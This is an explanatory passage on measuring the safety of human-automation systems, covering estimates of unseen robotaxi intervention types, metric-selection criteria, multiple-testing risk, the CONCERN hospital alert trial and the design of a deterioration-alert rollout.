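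The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure severity. The next new kind of intervention could involve a sofa in the road or a fault that kills somebody. The estimate also covers only logged events, so it leaves out any situation in which the vehicle should have requested help but didn't.

The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds remain unseen. A 3% chance could come from 100 unseen kinds that each make up 0.03% of interventions, or from 10,000 that each make up 0.0003%. The National Academies similarly ask whether there is a way to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from machine learning training data. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a minimum for the number of unseen kinds. It is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 60² / (2 × 25), or 72 unseen kinds, but there could be far more, because extremely rare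 kinds are unlikely to appear in the log.

### Watching for surprises after deployment

Near-miss reports can reveal kinds of events that no tester had listed. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it also rises when people become more willing to report. The content of the reports is more useful if the form has room for a description. If the form offers only fixed categories, people will file a new kind of event under the closest existing category.

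A company can also track how often new kinds of events appear. In this invented example, a robotaxi fleet grows during the year and receives a major software update at the start of the fourth quarter.

| Quarter | Miles (millions) | New kinds of intervention | New kinds per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 44 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 25 |

The number of new kinds rises slightly over the first three quarters, but the rate falls because the fleet is driving more. The rate should fall as the company encounters more of the situations that occur in its cities. After the update, the rate doubles at the same mileage. The update may have introduced new problems, or the new software may request help in situations that the old software handled badly without requesting it. Either way, the company has a reason to investigate before anybody is hurt.

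A falling rate is good news only if people still record surprises as carefully as before. To check this, the company could review a random sample of recordings each quarter and see what share of the surprises in them had been logged.

Accident data leave out most of what operators do to keep a system safe. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) reports that studies have implicated human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, but that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. In a hypothetical set of 10 million flights with 10 accidents, up to 8 accidents would involve human error. A study of only the accidents would miss the about 2 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction.

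Many malfunctions would presumably have done little harm if ignored, so we can't conclude that pilots prevented 2 million accidents. To estimate how many interventions prevented harm, a company could replay a sample of them in a simulator without the operator's action. It should also record what the operator noticed and how. The two Turkish Airlines crews who overrode the faulty autothrottle on flights before the Schiphol crash would have been worth studying this way, because they had found a way to handle the failure.

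Holbrook and Null mainly worry that designers who have only data on errors may restrict what operators can do, or remove them altogether, without knowing what the operators contributed. Records of prevented harm show that contribution. They can also show where a system depends on people to make up for faults that designers should fix.

### Can anyone measure adaptability in advance?

Some researchers think that an organisation's general ability to adapt can be measured before anything goes wrong. David Woods, one of the researchers behind the nurse experiment, argues that adaptive capacity exists before a disruption, as a potential to change plans and move resources. Erik Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is a set of questions meant to assess this potential by asking how well an organisation responds, monitors, learns and anticipates. Some of this potential is easy to count. For example,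 a robotaxi company can work out how many extra requests its remote staff could answer before a backlog builds up.

The objection is that people recognise adaptability only in hindsight. Investigators praise a crew for adapting when it departs from procedure and lands safely, but blame it for breaking the rules when the same departure ends in a crash. A score based on such judgements would be as circular as using "loss of situation awareness" to explain an accident.

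A feature that helps in one unforeseen situation can do harm in another. A link between two control centres lets one take over from the other, but it can also spread a fault between them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that more varied and interconnected systems with more resources may cope better with unknown threats, but may also cost more and handle known threats worse.

The group that ran the drone experiment has also tried to measure flexibility from the pattern of a team's messages, which doesn't require knowing in advance what will fail. The researchers noted who sent a message in each minute and calculated how much of the pattern repeated. In an earlier experiment with 30 teams, those with a computer program as pilot communicated rigidly, and those with an untrained human pilot communicated erratically. Teams with an expert pilot fell in between and performed best. But an expert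 pilot would probably improve a team's results however the team communicated, so this doesn't show that moderate flexibility was the cause.

Researchers can avoid the charge of hindsight by making predictions before the event. They could score teams on one set of failures, then test whether the scores predict how the same teams handle very different failures written by outsiders. They would have to allow for ordinary skill, since some teams may do well at everything. They would also need a lot of teams, because with 22, a correlation below about 0.42 would not be statistically significant.

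The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Landman found that pilots coped better with an unexpected situation after varied and unpredictable training, which suggests that some of the ability to adapt carries over. In the drone experiment, however, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the AI failures as the missions went on, so any general improvement in adapting was too small to help with both. Adaptability scores may well predict how teams handle situations moderately different from those in the test. But researchers can check predictions about situations unlike anything in the test only when one occurs, and a handful of such events would be too few to show whether a score predicted the outcomes or matched them by luck.

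## Choosing a small set of metrics for a particular system

No evaluation can use every measure described so far. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) lists dozens of possible measures of the human, the machine and the team for military testers. Measuring everything is expensive and increases the risk of chance findings.

### Five criteria

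Donmez, Pina and Cummings (2008), in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, propose five criteria for judging a metric.

| Criterion | Question to ask | A metric that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental constraints | Can we afford it, and does it suit the place and stage of testing? | Response to a rare failure, in a short trial on real equipment |
| Comprehensive understanding | Does it answer the main question or help explain other results? | A second workload measure that leads to the same conclusion as the first |
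| Construct validity | Does it capture what we want to measure? | Operators' ratings of their own situation awareness |
| Statistical efficiency | Will it give enough observations, and large enough differences, to analyse? | A count of missed events when hardly anybody misses one |
| Efficiency of the measuring technique | Can we collect it without disturbing the operator or the task? | Gaze, if operators have to wear an uncomfortable eye tracker |

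The redundant workload measure comes from the laboratory's own experiment on alarm sounds for drone operators. Participants filled in the NASA questionnaire and also acknowledged radio calls as a secondary task. Neither measure differed between the sounds, and Pina and colleagues concluded that the secondary task had added nothing. That conclusion is a little harsh, because agreement between two very different methods is some evidence that neither is misleading. But the experimenters did not measure where operators directed their attention, which would probably have been more informative.

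People rating their own awareness don't know what they have missed, and the same score could also mean different things for different people. In a study cited by Donmez and colleagues, about half the participants based their rating on how much information they had attended to, and the other half based it on how much they thought they had overlooked.

A measure can also lack construct validity because it barely changes when the construct does. For example, performance on the main task usually holds steady as workload rises until the operator has no spare capacity left, so it can't distinguish an easy job from one that is almost too much.

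Some metrics may interfere with others. For example, freezing a simulation to test awareness could affect response times in the same session. Donmez and colleagues therefore recommend judging the metrics as a set. Crandall and Cummings do too, and they think the set should cover the most important aspects of performance, show the limits of both people and machines, and predict results in untested conditions.

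The criteria often conflict. Crashes, for example, do well on the second criterion but badly on the fourth, and reaction times often do the opposite.

### Scoring costs and benefits

Donmez and Cummings later turned the criteria into a formula. Testers give each criterion a weight, score how well a metric meets it, and do the same for costs:

benefit = sum of (weight of each benefit × how far the metric provides it)

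cost = sum of (weight of each cost × how far the metric incurs it)

They then rank the metrics by benefit minus cost. The invented example below compares two ways to measure situation awareness, with weights and scores from 0 to 1.

| | Weight | Questionnaire | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: construct validity | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Benefit: little disturbance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
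| Cost: money | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cost: time | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Benefit minus cost | | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The questionnaire scores highest because it is cheap and easy to use, even though construct validity has the largest weight and the questionnaire hardly measures awareness. A safer method is to set a minimum for construct validity, reject any metric below it, and use the formula only to compare the rest.

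In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Donmez and Cummings (2010) tried the method on 31 human factors practitioners. The participants read about a planned experiment on drone operators and chose from three workload measures: a secondary task, the NASA questionnaire and pupil size. They then set the weights and scores with two software tools, comparing items in pairs in one and dragging items into ranked slots in the other. Afterward, they could change their choice.

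Among the 15 people who had to pick a single measure, the ranking tool recommended their original choice 87% of the time, and the paired comparisons did so 73% of the time. The paired comparisons also took about seven minutes longer.

This is weak support for the method because the participants supplied the weights and scores, so the results mostly reflected their own opinions. The experiment also didn't test whether the chosen measures would have worked better in a real study. Participants found the list of criteria useful, rating it 4.4 out of 5 on average. Donmez and Cummings suggest that the tools may be most valuable as a reminder of what to consider, but a printed checklist would provide much of that benefit.

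### Why more metrics mean more chance findings

The sixteen participants who could choose more than one measure had to say how the number of measures affects the risk of a false positive. Six got it wrong, and five of them said that using fewer measures increased the risk. Some may have misread the screen, but the mistake matters because the risk rises quickly with each added measure.

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Suppose testers compare two identical systems on 20 independent metrics. The chance that all 20 tests correctly find no difference is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. With five metrics, the chance of a false positive is about 23%.

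The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each result then needs a p-value below 0.0025, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%. But this makes real differences harder to find. An experiment that has an 80% chance of detecting an effect when it tests one metric would have only about a 41% chance of detecting the same size of effect on any given metric when it tests 20. Getting back to 80% would take almost twice as many participants with 20 metrics, and about one and a half times as many with five.

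In practice, metrics are rarely independent. For example, an operator who responds slowly to one alarm will often respond slowly to another. This makes testers less likely to get any false positives, but the ones they get will tend to come in groups and seem to confirm each other. Pina and colleagues therefore advise against reporting reaction times to different events as if they were separate findings.

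Testers can avoid most of these problems by choosing one metric in advance to decide the main question and using the others to explain the result. Signs of harm are an exception, because a strict correction makes harm easier to miss, and missing harm is usually worse than investigating a false alarm.

### What a combined score hides

Combining several metrics into one score also avoids multiple tests, but it can hide results that matter, as it did in a trial of a hospital alert called CONCERN. The alert estimates each patient's risk from patterns in nurses' records and shows it to staff as green, yellow or red. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to have the alert or not.

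| First serious event | With the alert (33,024 stays) | Without it (27,869 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) |
| Either of these | 686 (2.08%) | 642 (2.30%) |

The combined rate of deaths and transfers was about 10% lower with the alert. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36% lower, but the risk of a transfer was 25% higher. If there had been 386 deaths and 300 transfers in the alert group, the combined rate would have been the same, but deaths would have been 23% more common than without the alert.

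Weighting the events doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends heavily on who chooses the weights. If each death counted as much as ten transfers, the combined improvement would be 35% instead of 10%.

It isn't obvious whether a transfer should count as good or bad. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), listed unanticipated transfers among the outcomes the alert was meant to reduce. They increased instead, and CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* described the increase as timely escalation of care. That is plausible because deaths fell. If deaths had stayed the same, more transfers would probably have been a drawback. Readers can judge this only if they see transfers and deaths reported separately.

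*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for evaluating robots, separates outcomes by whether the robot completed its task and whether it did anything unacceptable. Its main measure is the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task without a violation. Here are invented results for three robots in 100 trials each.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
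|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| Unsafe success | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 9 | 4 | 30 |
| Unsafe failure | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 90 | 90 | 70 |

A and B complete the same number of tasks, but B is unsafe far more often. B and C have the same safe-success rate, but C never acts unsafely. Reporting all four outcomes shows both differences.

In the four counts, a light bump and a crushed hand are each one violation. The counts also don't separate necessary stops from needless ones, since both are safe failures, and a robot that stops too often is of little use. The proposal acknowledges these gaps and recommends also reporting how severe the violations were, the worst outcome, and how often people had to intervene.

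Even then, a record of safe outcomes may depend on operators who happened to be paying attention, as on the two flights before the Schiphol crash.

### When a metric becomes a target

People change their behaviour when somebody judges them by a metric, and the metric may then stop measuring what it used to. This happened on a small scale in Donmez and Cummings's experiment. The paired-comparison tool calculated how inconsistent participants' answers were and prompted them to try again if the score was above 0.1. One participant had to retry 14 times on a single set of comparisons. Participants who kept trying said that they sometimes forgot what they were evaluating and just adjusted their answers to get below 0.1, so their more consistent answers were not necessarily closer to what they thought.

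The government expected English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" recorded times to bring them under the limit.

CONCERN could be vulnerable to a similar problem. It relies on nurses assessing patients more often when they are worried, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025) explains. If a hospital began to reward nurses for recording more assessments, they would record more for patients they weren't worried about. The frequency of assessments would then be a weaker sign of risk, and the alert could become less accurate even though its software hadn't changed.

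Managers can discourage people from gaming a target by pairing it with a measure that gets worse when they do. For example, a hospital that sets a time limit for responding to alerts could also check how often somebody examined the patient, since staff can quickly click "acknowledge" without doing so. The hospital can also leave some measures out of staff appraisals.

### A hospital alert for deteriorating patients

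Suppose a group of hospitals wants to introduce an alert that uses vital signs and laboratory results to identify patients who are getting worse. The group turns the alert on in a randomly chosen half of its wards and uses the other half for comparison. The thresholds below are invented, and a real group would need to set its own before the trial.

| Measure | Would catch | Would miss | Stop the rollout if |
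|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: deaths per 1,000 admissions | An accurate alert that doesn't help patients | The reason for a change, and small changes | Deaths are clearly higher than in the comparison wards, or no lower after a large trial |
| Reliance: how often staff step up care after right alerts and after wrong ones | Staff who ignore alerts or follow them all | Patients who never triggered an alert | Staff act on fewer than 60% of right alerts, or on wrong ones almost as often as right ones |
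| Operator: share of routine checks on other patients done on time | Alerts that take nurses away from other patients | Checks that are on time but careless | The share falls by 5 percentage points more than in the comparison wards |
| Failure test: share of nurses who miss a deteriorating patient when the alert wrongly shows low risk | False reassurance | Other failures, and habits that take months to form | Nurses miss clearly more patients than colleagues without the alert |
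| After deployment: share of serious deteriorations with no alert at least an hour before | An alert that gets worse as patients, records or software change | Alerts that came in time but that nobody acted on | The share rises above a limit based on the trial |

**Outcome.** An accurate alert may not improve outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), 10.4% of patients with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of those without. But telling a nurse about the alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Results can also differ between wards. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a study in which deaths fell on one ward after staff began receiving alerts, but not on another.

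The hospitals should count every death, including deaths in intensive care. The CONCERN analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so it counted a patient who moved to intensive care and later died there as a transfer. An alert that led to more transfers could therefore appear to prevent deaths. This probably doesn't explain CONCERN's whole result, because the alert group had about 133 fewer deaths but only about 58 more transfers than it would have had at the usual-care rates.

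Deaths are also rare. If 0.95% of patients die without the alert, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 29,000 patients in each group, by the statistical standards used earlier for robotaxis. It takes more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A small hospital would have to join a larger trial or rely on the results of someone else's.

**Reliance.** Independent doctors should judge whether a random sample of alerts were right, based on the information available at the time. The hospitals can't judge this from what happened next, because an alert that leads to successful treatment will look like a false alarm.

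Most alerts will probably be wrong. *MultiCardioNet* (2026) cites a review in which older scoring systems needed about 7.1 alerts to find one deteriorating patient, and statistical models needed 4.9. Even with the statistical models, about four in five alerts were false. Staff who ignore many alerts may therefore be doing their job well, so the hospitals need to count ignored correct alerts separately from ignored false ones.

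**Operator.** Routine checks on other patients work like a secondary task. If nurses start to fall behind on them, the alerts are probably using up their spare capacity. Tracking these delays takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone. It also gives early warning of a problem with the alert itself, since late checks leave the alert with outdated information. The recorded times may be wrong, because nurses may enter a check long after doing it. An observer could compare a sample of entries with what happened on the ward.

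The **failure test** measures how often nurses miss a deterioration when the alert stays silent. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), common warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of deteriorations. In the test, a simulated patient gets worse while the display keeps showing low risk because new laboratory results have stopped arriving. Other nurses assess the same patient without the alert. If 40% of nurses with the alert and 15% of those without it miss the deterioration, about 36 nurses per group would be enough to detect the difference. Each nurse should face only one such surprise failure.

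If the alert group does much worse, the designers could make the display show when its information is out of date, then repeat the test with new nurses and a different fault.

**After deployment.** Suppose that half of all serious deteriorations during the trial came without a timely alert, and that the hospitals have about 40 deteriorations a month. Even if nothing changed, the monthly share would vary between about 35% and 65% most of the time, so a month at 70% would be a good reason to pause and investigate. The hospitals should also watch the total number of alerts, because an alert that went off for every patient would score perfectly on this measure.

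With five stopping rules, the hospitals will sometimes stop the rollout of a harmless alert. If each rule had a 5% chance of doing this, and the rules were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 23%. Checking the figures every month raises it further. The hospitals can reasonably accept this, since a pause usually does less harm than months with a harmful alert. But they should agree beforehand on what evidence would let them restart, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after spending a lot of money on the system.
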